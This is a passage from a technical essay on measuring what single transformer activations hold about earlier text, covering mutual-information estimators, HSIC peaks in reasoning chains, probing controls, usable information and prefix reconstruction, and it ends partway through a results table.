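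A paragraph of 100 tokens at 4 bits per token has an entropy of 400 bits, so the guarantee from a million samples covers less than an eighth of it. Certifying all 400 bits this way would take about 10⁵⁹ samples. The weak claim about summary positions is much easier to test, because whether a clause was positive or negative carries at most 1 bit. The strong claim, that a position holds the gist of a passage, may involve more information than can be certified from any feasible number of samples without further assumptions.

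A researcher can avoid the limit by building the test texts from templates filled in at random, because their entropy H(X) is then known exactly. A decoder's average loss on new texts gives an upper estimate of the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activation. Subtracting that loss from H(X) gives a valid lower bound on the mutual information, however large that is. But the result applies only to the template texts, which a model may process differently from ordinary prose.

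### Stable estimates can still be wrong

The limit applies to guarantees, so an estimator without one might still be accurate. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, tested this for protein language models, which are transformers trained on amino acid sequences. In an earlier study, they had used MINE to test whether the model ESM-2 loses information about interactions among three or four mutations faster than information about single mutations and pairs. The contrast was −0.107, which suggested that it does. When they repeated the study with the same code, data and random seeds, the contrast was −0.017, and its sign depended on how they built the mismatched pairs.

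Part of the problem was the statistic, which divided each final-layer score by the highest score in any layer, so noise in the highest score affected every ratio. Comparing average scores directly at one layer was much more stable. With this comparison, MINE and two related estimators gave the same sign for all three seeds, but InfoNCE gave −0.116, +0.041 and +0.091. Scores still varied for other reasons. One MINE score was −0.064 in the original run and +0.623 in the repeat. Rerunning the same code with the same seed on two machines reproduced one value exactly on each machine.

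The audit then tested MINE and its two stable relatives on synthetic data with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, about the typical activation size for a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The data contained a single number, added along one fixed direction, plus random noise in every direction. At the stronger signal level, the true mutual information was 0.59 nats. With 7,352 training examples, the three estimators recovered between 0.07 and 0.19 nats. A critic that received only the component along the correct direction recovered 93 percent of the true value in 5,120 dimensions and nearly 99 percent in 4,096. This control had less to search for and only one input dimension, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered. It does show that the information was there and that the ordinary critics missed most of it.

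The failed estimates were fairly consistent across random seeds, so agreement between repeated runs isn't enough to show that an estimate is accurate. Even if the estimates for a comma and the next word are both too low, comparing them can mislead. The critic may miss more information at one position because the relevant direction is harder to find there, and the researcher would then wrongly report a difference in content. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend estimating a noise floor from deliberately mismatched pairs, running at least three independent replications, and trying at least two ways of building the mismatched pairs. Someone comparing positions could also add a known signal to the real activations at each position and check that the estimator recovers it equally well at both.

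### Kernel dependence, which has no unit of information

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, checks whether texts with similar activations also have similar values of some other variable. It measures similarity with a kernel, usually the Gaussian one:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the kernel width σ. From n paired observations, one builds an n × n matrix K of similarities between activations and another, L, of similarities between values of the other variable, and computes

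HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and H subtracts averages from rows and columns. The documentation of hyppo, a software package for independence tests, gives almost the same formula, with n² in the denominator.

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. It is also easy to estimate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation* (Szabó, 2024) reports that no estimator can improve on this rate in general. But HSIC contains no logarithm of a probability, so its value isn't in bits or nats, and twice the HSIC doesn't mean twice the information. The score also depends on the kernel width σ, and it stops reflecting the data if σ is so large that all pairs look equally similar or so small that no two observations look similar.

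### "MI peaks" in chains of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, used HSIC to find the steps at which its activation is most informative about the correct answer. They ran six such models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 competition math problems and recorded the last layer's activation at each of about 500 steps. They also ran the correct answer through the same model and scored the dependence between each step's activation and the answer's activation. A step is an "MI peak" if its score is above Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores for that problem.

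Between 0.5 and 4.8 percent of steps were peaks, depending on the model. The same rule would flag about 0.35 percent of values from a normal distribution, so the lowest of these rates is not remarkable. The most frequent words at the peaks included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which Qian and colleagues call thinking tokens. The models' counterparts without reasoning training had weaker peaks.

The study matched each peak to a word by applying the model's output layer to the activation and taking the most likely token. This is the token the model is about to write, so the activation belongs to the position before it. When the token is a "Wait" that opens a sentence, that position is often a period or a line break. The peaks could therefore be related to boundary tokens, although the paper attributes them to words such as "Wait". But the peaks come from the last layer, whose activations are not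 available to later positions, so they can't show that the model stores anything at boundary tokens for later use.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. HSIC needs many paired observations, but one step's activation and one answer's activation make only one pair. Qian and colleagues' appendix gives the HSIC formula with n observations but doesn't specify what the observations are. Mutual information has a counterpart for single pairs, pointwise mutual information, and *Pointwise HSIC* (Yokoi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar one from HSIC, but both compare the pair with a larger collection of pairs.

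*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) reports following the original implementation, which uses the first 512 entries of each activation. The entries therefore seem to serve as the observations, with entry 1 of the step's activation paired with entry 1 of the answer's, and so on. If so, the score measures resemblance between the two vectors, in the sense that entries with similar values in one also have similar values in the other. It involves no set of alternative answers, so it can't measure how much the activation reduces uncertainty about which answer is correct.

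With a Gaussian kernel, the printed formula can't give a score much above 1, but the average for one 32-billion-parameter model is 4.04, so the actual calculation must include some scaling that the formula leaves out. The average for the 70-billion-parameter model is only 0.06. A gap that large probably reflects the scale of the models' activations more than the information those activations carry about the answers.

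Exact mutual information with the answer couldn't peak this way. The problem determines its correct answer, and by the injectivity theorem the activation at the first step already determines the problem, so the mutual information is at its maximum from the start. Qian and colleagues prove that more information about the answer allows a lower error rate, but their proof applies to exact mutual information, not to the HSIC scores, and its upper bound on errors also assumes an ideal reader.

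### How much the kernel width matters

Qian and colleagues chose the width σ by searching between 50 and 400. Yauw and colleagues kept σ at 50 for two Qwen models, but for a Llama model they set it to the median distance between each problem's activations. They also added code, logic and commonsense questions, with 200 problems of each kind. With σ set this way, the Llama model had at least one peak in 87 to 97 percent of the problems of each kind. The smaller Qwen model, with σ at 50, had peaks in 63 percent of math problems but in none of the logic problems.

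For the smaller Qwen model, increasing the width σ from 10 to 200 raised the share of math problems with a peak from 52 to 94 percent. For logic problems, the share was 41.5 percent at σ = 10, zero at 25 and 50, and 60.5 percent at 200. At widths of 25 or less, most peaks were at punctuation and whitespace. At 100 or more, words such as "So" and "The" became the main peak tokens in logic and commonsense questions. In math, the domain of the original study, the most common peak tokens for this model were punctuation, whitespace and digits at every width. A researcher could therefore make either commas or thinking tokens look special by changing σ.

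The peaks also rarely recur. Yauw and colleagues had each model solve the same math problems three times with some randomness in the choice of words. Of all the tokens that were peaks in any of the three runs, only 9 to 28 percent on average were peaks in all three, depending on the model. They conclude that the number of peaks in a single run is more informative than which tokens are peaks. According to their summary, problems that a model solves reliably have fewer peaks than problems it solves by luck. This seems to conflict with their definitions, under which a reliably solved problem must have at least one peak that recurs in all three runs. For the larger Qwen model, 99 of the 120 "lucky" problems had no peaks in any run.

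### Suppressing the thinking tokens

Qian and colleagues also tested whether the words at the peaks matter by setting the probability of generating them to zero. Accuracy on three math benchmarks fell substantially, while suppressing the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little effect. The decline was uneven, partly because models generated substitutes, such as "But wait" for "Wait".

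This is good evidence that a reasoning model does worse if it can't write "So" or "Wait", but not that the activations at the peaks hold the answer. Suppressing a word changes the reasoning text, and with it every later activation. The word may matter because it starts a check of the previous step, regardless of what the activation before it contained. The comparison with other tokens is also weaker than it looks, because the paper doesn't mention matching them for frequency. Most tokens in a large vocabulary hardly ever appear in a math solution, so banning a random selection would do little harm.

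In another experiment, Qian and colleagues ran the activation through a middle or upper layer a second time whenever the model generated a thinking token. This raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition problems by a relative 20 percent. But they repeated the layer based on the word, not on a high HSIC score, and compared the result only with the unmodified model. They didn't test repeating the layer at other words, so the gain could come from the extra computation alone.

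### Entropy that levels off as the prefix grows

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how the information at a position changes with the length of the prefix. It uses a binary autoencoder, a small network that turns each activation into a string of bits and then tries to reconstruct the activation from them. By default, the string has four times as many bits as the activation has entries. A linear map followed by a threshold sets each bit to 0 or 1, and a second linear map reconstructs the activation. Training penalizes reconstruction errors, bits with high entropy and correlations between bits, which pushes the network toward the most compact code that still reconstructs the activations well.

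The estimate adds up the entropies of the individual bits. Since the model and the code involve no randomness, the prefix determines the bits, and the entropy of the code C equals its mutual information with the prefix P:

I(P; C) = H(C) − H(C | P) = H(C)

Cho and colleagues checked the method on synthetic vectors built from r independent on-off choices, which have an entropy of r bits. The estimates were close to r, but clearly too high without the penalties on entropy and correlation.

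They then ran 262,144 texts through Llama 3.2-1B and trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and position, with positions doubling from 1 to 1,024. In each layer, the entropy rose with the length of the prefix and then leveled off. Deeper layers leveled off later and at higher values. Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth for each layer, beyond which the model discards or distorts information about the prefix.

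The leveling off is more believable than the height of the plateau. The sum of the bits' entropies equals the entropy of the whole code only if the bits are independent, and the penalty removes only correlations between pairs. Any remaining dependence makes the sum too high. The sample is too small to determine how much dependence remains, because directly counting whole codes in 262,144 (2¹⁸) samples could never give more than 18 bits. The paper's entropy formula also includes only the term for ones, −p log₂ p, and omits the term for zeros, so taken literally it gives half a bit for a fair coin flip.

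The code's entropy can level off even if the mapping from prefixes to activations is injective, because the code keeps only part of the activation. Suppose an activation were a single number, such as 3.0000172, whose leading digit depends on the last few words and whose later digits depend on the earlier text. A code that stores only the leading digit stops gaining entropy after a few words, while the full number still differs for every prefix and its exact mutual information with the prefix keeps growing. A binary autoencoder similarly tends to omit small differences, because leaving them out hardly affects the reconstruction. The plateau therefore shows that the large-scale variety among activations stops growing. It doesn't show that the model has discarded the older text, and a later layer may still be sensitive to small differences that the autoencoder omits.

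The choice of positions also limits what the experiment can show about summarizing. Position 64 might be a comma in one text and a noun in another, so the curves average over all kinds of tokens. The same method could compare commas with the tokens right after them at equal prefix lengths, but the published curves don't separate the two.

A second experiment in the same study did hold the token constant. Each prompt contained sentences from film reviews labeled with their sentiment, followed by an unlabeled sentence and "sentiment:". Cho and colleagues measured the entropy at the final colon, where the model predicts the label. Adding examples lowered the entropy, even though the prefix was longer and the model's answers were more accurate. Cho and colleagues conclude that the examples help the model remove information irrelevant to the task. The result is consistent with this, but the entropy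 would also fall if the irrelevant details were still in the activation and had become too small for the code to register.

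## Probing a position for a chosen property

Probing measures information about one property at a time, such as whether the last clause was positive or negative. A probe can extract only some of the information in an activation, so its scores can differ between positions even when their exact mutual information must be the same. But the score then depends on the probe as well as the activation, and researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

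### From activations to a score

Suppose the question is whether the comma in "Maria sold the old boat, and" carries the verb. The researcher runs the model on several thousand texts in which a clause with "sold" or "bought" ends in a comma, and saves the comma's activation a from one layer. The label y is 1 for "sold" and 0 for "bought". A common choice of probe is a logistic classifier:

p(y = 1 | a) = σ(w · a + b)

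The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to give the correct labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses such a probe to test whether models such as Llama-3.1-8B distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probe reads the activation at the last token, which is generally a punctuation mark.

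Only a probe's score on new texts counts. When activations have 2,048 entries, a linear probe can, barring unlucky coincidences, reach 100 percent on up to 2,049 training texts even if the labels are random. The new texts should also use different words where possible. If the label is whether Maria gained or lost something, a probe may learn only the traces of "sold" and "bought". Testing it on "donated" and "inherited" shows whether it has learned anything more general.

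The score also needs baselines. The simplest is to always guess the most common label, and another is the same probe at layer 0, before the model has processed any context. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which predicts how much text a model has yet to write, found that a layer-0 probe did far worse than one with access to all layers, so the signal can't come from the current token alone. At a comma, the layer-0 baseline is too easy to beat, because commas start out identical apart from a possible position code and the probe can do little more than guess the most common label. A classifier that sees only the last word or two before the comma is harder to beat. So is the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, whose attention still mixes earlier words into the comma's activation.

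### Turning accuracy into bits

Fano's inequality converts a probe's accuracy into a lower bound on mutual information. For K equally likely labels and an error rate e,

I(Y; A) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the same yes-or-no entropy as before. Take 100 possible verbs and a probe that names the right one 80 percent of the time. Before the guess, the uncertainty is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. After the guess, it is still unclear whether the guess was right, which takes 0.72 bits to settle. In the 20 percent of cases where it was wrong, 99 verbs remain, which takes up to 6.63 bits, or 1.33 bits averaged over all cases. The activation therefore carries at least 6.64 − 0.72 − 1.33 ≈ 4.6 bits about the verb.

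The bound assumes the worst case, in which a wrong guess leaves all 99 other verbs equally likely. If the probe only confused verbs in fixed pairs, such as "sold" with "resold" and "bought" with "acquired", the same accuracy would imply 5.9 bits. The 80 percent accuracy is also an estimate from 1,000 test texts, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. At 77.5 percent, the bound falls to 4.4 bits.

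If the labels aren't equally likely, the bound must use the actual entropy H(Y) instead of log₂ K. When nine texts in ten have "sold", a probe that always guesses "sold" is right 90 percent of the time, and the corrected bound is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (Wang, Ding and Zou, 2025) uses a version of the bound that assumes every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Words such as "the" are much more common than others in real text, so this version can overstate the information. The paper's linear decoder also seems to recover each token from the vector at that token's own position, which wouldn't show how much of a sentence any one position holds. The paper reports that GPT-style models first gain information and then discard it in late layers. By the injectivity theorem, the exact information shouldn't fall, so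 it's more likely that the tokens become harder to recover with a linear decoder in those layers.

The lower bound based on a decoder's loss uses a probe's probabilities, which contain more detail than its guesses. For a probe, the loss is its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct label, and the bound is the entropy of the labels, H(Y), minus this loss. Overconfidence raises the loss and so lowers the bound. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, probes predicted the answers to four-choice questions. At one position, the probes for all five trained models beat a random-label control by more than 25 percentage points. Yet for several of the models the cross-entropy was higher than H(Y), so the bound was 0. A probe that is often right but nearly certain when it is wrong can produce this combination. Recalibrating its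 probabilities on separate texts should help.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this kind of score into a definition of information. They fix a family V of allowed readers, for example all linear classifiers, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest cross-entropy that any reader in the family can reach:

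H_V(Y | A) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y | a)]

Usable information is how much this falls when the reader gets to see the activation:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when the readers are unrestricted, but when they are restricted it can increase as the model processes the activation. Suppose that at layer 10 the comma's activation has two entries, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that the verb was "sold" exactly when their signs match. A linear reader can only weight the entries and add them up, and no choice of weights does better than a coin flip, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the feed-forward block multiplies the two entries and stores the product in a third, a linear reader gets the verb right every time, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the multiplication.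 Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which makes it readable without adding information.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, if the family is simple enough and its readers' log-probabilities are bounded. The limit that McAllester and Stratos found for mutual information does not apply, because the estimate covers only readers in the family.

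### Subtracting what the token and its place reveal

Suppose half the test texts have "sold" and half have "bought", so the verb's entropy is 1 bit. A linear probe at the comma assigns 95 percent probability to each guess and is right 95 percent of the time. Its cross-entropy is 0.29 bits, so the activation has 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 usable bits about the verb.

Some of this may have nothing to do with stored content. If the "sold" texts are longer, for example, the comma's position in the input already helps predict the verb. If a reader who knows only the token and its position is right 80 percent of the time, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. If also seeing the activation raises that to 96 percent, 0.24 bits remain. The activation then adds 0.72 − 0.24 = 0.48 bits to what the token and its position reveal.

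This is conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed. They train one probe on the baseline B together with the activation and another on B together with a vector of zeros, and subtract:

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A)

Older work scored the activation and the baseline separately and took the difference, which here gives 0.71 − 0.28 = 0.43 bits. This method penalizes the activation for lacking information that the baseline has. In an extreme case, an activation might record a word's part of speech only when the word is used unusually, such as "run" as a noun. It would score worse than the plain word embedding, even though it contains exactly the information the embedding lacks.

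The choice of method can change how layers compare. ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, has two layers above its word embeddings. By the older method, the first layer carried 0.20 bits more information about a word's part of speech than the embeddings did, and the second carried 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, halving the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, Hewitt and colleagues found that the part-of-speech information missing from the embedding persisted into much deeper layers than the older method had suggested. Conditioning did not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

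*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a ceiling to this floor by measuring how well the full input predicts the label. If a reader of the whole prefix could recover only 0.6 bits about a clause's sentiment because the texts are ambiguous, then 0.55 bits at the comma is nearly all the information available.

### How strong should the probe be?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, objected that an accurate probe may have learned the task by itself. If an activation identifies its word, a powerful enough probe can memorize a label for each word, even if the activation doesn't represent the label more directly. To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the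 random ones.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

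In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead that a researcher who wants to know how much information an activation contains should use the strongest probe available, because the best probe gives the tightest lower bound on mutual information. On this view, learning the task and finding the information are the same thing. They also saw no reason to penalize memorization, since it is part of knowing a language.

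Pimentel and colleagues' own results show the difficulty with this policy. They trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and compared multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For part of speech, the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, including English, where the difference was 0.16 bits. Several differences were negative, which is impossible for the exact quantities, because under their assumptions BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probes had failed to extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers would learn about language from perfect probes but nothing about the model, and they called for a measure of how easy information is to extract.

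Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, supplied one. A sender knows the activations and the labels, and a receiver knows only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the cost of learning the probe. In the online version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels:

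L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and θᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks.

This measure can distinguish two positions whose probes reach the same final accuracy. Suppose 10,000 texts each contain "sold" or "bought", and probes at the comma and at the next word both end up identifying the verb 95 percent of the time. If the comma's probe reaches that accuracy after 100 examples and guesses at random until then, encoding the labels takes about 2,900 bits. If the next word's probe guesses at random for 5,000 examples first, encoding them takes about 6,400 bits, so the verb is easier to learn from the comma.

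Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a large probe, using Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags were within six points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to send. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the real tags still took fewer bits. A variational version, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. The score still depends on the number of texts and on which probes the sender and receiver agree to use.

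The strongest probe is best for showing that a comma's activation holds at least a given number of bits about the verb, as long as the test texts are new. But it can't show that the comma is special, because a perfect probe would do equally well at every position after the verb. Ranking positions requires a limited probe or a measure of effort such as code length. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends interpreting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, and it warns that a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. It cites a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure better than comparable linear ones in several languages. Reporting results for a range of probes makes sense in practice, because a comma's advantage over its neighbors may vanish as the probe gets stronger.

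### Controls that work when every token is a comma

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe. Hewitt and Liang's version of this check does not work for a study of commas. They assign one random tag to each distinct word, so every comma gets the same tag, and a probe can score 100 percent by always predicting that tag.

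One solution is to attach the random labels to the earlier text. If each verb gets its own random label, a probe at the comma can predict that label only by identifying the verb and memorizing the pairing. The gap between the probe's score on these labels and its score on a real property, such as whether Maria gained or lost something, then means the same as selectivity.

Another control is to shuffle labels within groups that share a feature the probe could use as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts from a single activation in a chain of reasoning whether patching it into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The study therefore shuffles labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each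 position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. Probes are scored by the probability that they rank a random success above a random failure, for which guessing gives 0.5. The probes trained on unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. For commas, shuffling labels among texts with equally long prefixes would control for the comma's position.

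### Probing each word for its neighbors

The controls matter less if no other word in the test sentences reveals the answer. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, built five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained probes to predict a feature of one word from the activation at another. For example, a probe might predict from the activation at "questioned" whether the subject was singular or plural. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences. To check that no other word revealed the answer, they ran the same probes on GloVe embeddings, which don't depend on context. The GloVe probes did no better than chance except at the target word itself.

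They tested the last layer of BERT and of the original GPT from 2018, along with ELMo's top layer. GPT is the only one of the three that processes text strictly from left to right, as current chatbots do. Probes on its activations were at chance before the subject, because the causal mask blocks information from later words. From the subject onward, probes could decode the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from nearly every activation, including the one at the second "the". The exception was the subject noun, where animacy was harder to decode than at the verb or the object. Inserting a relative clause between subject and verb hardly changed the pattern. BERT's activations carried this information more selectively, and at words other than the subject, probes recovered the subject's gender only about 75 percent of the time.

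Identifying the word itself was much harder. When the probe had to pick the subject from 30 nouns, its accuracy was far above chance but well below 100 percent. A yes-or-no feature takes at most 1 bit and one noun out of 30 takes 4.9 bits, so a probe can score perfectly on several features even if the activation only partly identifies the word.

These models are long out of date and the study didn't probe punctuation, but it is still relevant because it compared every word in the sentence. A function word such as "the" can carry a subject's features about as well as the verb does, so a researcher can't tell whether a high score at a comma is unusual without checking the words around it.

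### Choosing the wrong variable

A researcher can also choose the wrong property to label. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. They first tried probing and patching but made little progress. In hindsight, they write, their probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current token position and the line width.

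They made progress after breaking the activations down into features without using labels. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line separately from the line's total width. Activations at line breaks have their own features for the width of the line that just ended, and attention heads at later tokens compare that width with the current count. A line break therefore seems to hold one named variable about the text before it, as the weak claim about summarizing requires. Probing it only for the fused quantity might have missed this.

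A probe can predict a property almost perfectly and still misrepresent how the model stores it. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5 percent of the variation in character count (R² = 0.985), yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions, rather than a straight line. The regression can still work because position along one direction can be enough to predict the count, even though the curve also winds through other directions. The curve matters because an attention head can rotate it to line up a count with a slightly larger line width, which isn't possible with a single number on a line.

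### Inherited from the previous word or built on the spot

A comma's activation may resemble that of the word before it only because both draw on almost the same prefix. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to estimate this kind of overlap for words that can be a noun or a verb, such as "walk". The method averages the activations for each word in each role and isolates what is specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb, apart from what "walk" contributes in either role and what all verbs share.

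This remainder might come entirely from the context, since "the" tends to precede nouns and "to" tends to precede verbs. To find out, Houghton and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts each activation from the previous one in the same layer:

h_t ≈ W h_{t−1}

The map was trained on other words, so it could learn how context generally carries over but nothing specific to "walk". In the last layer of six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the map's predictions accounted for 8 to 21 percent of the word-specific remainder. The other 79 to 92 percent seems to arise at the word itself. Using a nonlinear map changed these shares by at most 3 percentage points.

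The comparison matters because their probe alone can't make this distinction. After they removed the average difference between nouns and verbs, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses 94 percent of the time in the largest Pythia model, compared with 50 percent when the labels were shuffled. But each activation still contains traces of a preceding "the" or "to", which could help the probe.

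Someone studying commas could train such a map on other tokens, use it to predict each comma's activation from that of the word before, and probe the prediction and the remainder separately. If the clause's sentiment were readable only from the prediction, general carryover from "boat" could explain its presence at the comma. If it were readable from the remainder, the model might have copied it to the comma from words before "boat", or computed it at the comma from information already present at "boat".

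### What a high score at a comma establishes

Suppose a linear probe predicts the sentiment of the preceding clause from the activation at a comma with 95 percent accuracy, on new texts with balanced labels and after suitable controls. The activation then carries at least 0.71 bits about sentiment in such texts, in a linearly readable form. Any later layer could also use this information, since attention can apply linear maps.

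The score doesn't show that the model represents sentiment as such. Positive clauses may also differ from negative ones in topic or in the presence of "not", and a probe will use any difference that helps predict the label. The score also reveals little about the rest of the clause, since sentiment accounts for at most 1 bit. Adding up the scores for several labels can overstate the total, because related labels share some information.

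Simple sentences allow a more complete test because they contain little besides a subject, verb and object. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of these parts on a language model's last-layer activation at the period, and all three were highly accurate. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a trained decoder can reconstruct such sentences in full from the period. These results don't show that the period holds the sentence in condensed form, and later positions can't access information in the last layer.

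A high score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which probes found features that a model didn't use for its task. Only interventions can show whether a model uses a feature, so studies of amnesic probing and of rhymes at line ends change the activations as well as probing them.

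## Reconstructing or describing the context from one activation

A probe on a comma's activation can detect only the property it was trained to predict. A reader that outputs text is not limited to one property, so in principle it could reveal everything the activation holds about the earlier text. Some readers write out the prefix word for word, some use the activation to continue a nearly empty prompt, and others describe the prefix in a few sentences. But all of these readers are language models, which can produce plausible text from very little information, so it is hard to tell how much of their output came from the activation.

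### Writing out the prefix

Razzhigaev and colleagues score each token by how well a decoder can write out the text before it. Their method, part of the LLM-Microscope toolkit, has four steps:

1. The model under study processes a text, and the researcher saves the vectors at one position from all layers.
2. A trainable linear layer pools these vectors into one, and a small two-layer network turns the result into a vector e.
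3. A trainable copy of the original model receives e as its input and tries to reproduce the prefix.
4. Training adjusts the pooling layer, the small network and the copy together, so that the true prefix becomes more probable.

The score for token i is

C_i = −log P(w₁, …, w_{i−1} | e_i)

and a low score means that the decoder found the true prefix likely. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained the decoder on simple stories, textbook passages and code, then scored random fragments of Wikipedia articles. In every model they examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest average scores, and nouns had the highest. They suggest that models may use these minor tokens to gather memory or overall meaning.

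### Why a comma might score better than a noun

Turning these scores into lower bounds on mutual information would require the entropy of the prefixes, which is unknown for ordinary text and may differ between commas and nouns. Much of the decoder's success also comes from the English it learned in training. Suppose the decoder's total loss on a 50-token prefix is 200 bits without an activation, 180 bits with a comma's activation and 185 bits with a noun's. The activations then contribute 20 and 15 bits. But if text before nouns is 5 bits harder to predict, its loss without an activation is 205 bits, and both activations contribute 20 bits even though the scores are still 180 and 185. Only a decoder trained without the activation could distinguish these cases, and Razzhigaev and colleagues report no such baseline.

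A decoder that receives only the token, without its context, would be an even better baseline. It would probably do better on nouns than on punctuation, since "boat" gives some clue about the earlier text and a comma gives almost none. Subtracting this baseline would therefore widen the gap, so the ranking is unlikely to come from information in the tokens themselves.

Longer prefixes also produce higher scores, because the formula adds up the bits for every token in the prefix. At 3 bits per token, a position after 10 tokens scores 30 and a position after 100 tokens scores 300. Averaging per token would remove this effect, but one vector would still have to cover ten times as much text. The study compares parts of speech without matching prefix lengths. This could favor determiners slightly, since "the" comes before its noun, but it should count against a comma that comes after the noun.

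The sum also stops just before the current token. The activation at "boat" has to represent the boat, which doesn't count toward its score, while the activation at a comma has almost nothing to represent about the comma itself. The two activations could carry the same total amount of information and still get different scores. Nouns may also hold the context in a form that is harder to read. Tokens with better scores tended to have vectors that change more linearly from layer to layer, although the correlation varied from 0.05 to 0.56 across 13 models.

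Pooling over layers hides which layers hold the information. The decoder may rely on vectors from the last layer, which later positions can't access. In several model families, this kind of decoder recovers earlier text more easily from commas than from nouns, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident. But it could arise even if the model gathers no more context at commas.

### Deleting words from the input

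Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed such tokens from the input and tested four models on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and BABILong-4k scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. Some conditions removed all punctuation, all articles or all stop words, which are common function words such as "the", "and" and "in". In another, GPT-4o chose which stop words and punctuation marks to delete, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Each cell gives accuracy on MMLU, then on BABILong-4k:

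| Model | Original | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.430 / 0.388 | 0.419 / 0.359 | 0.415 / 0.389 | 0.365 / 0.331 | 0.403 / 0.360 |
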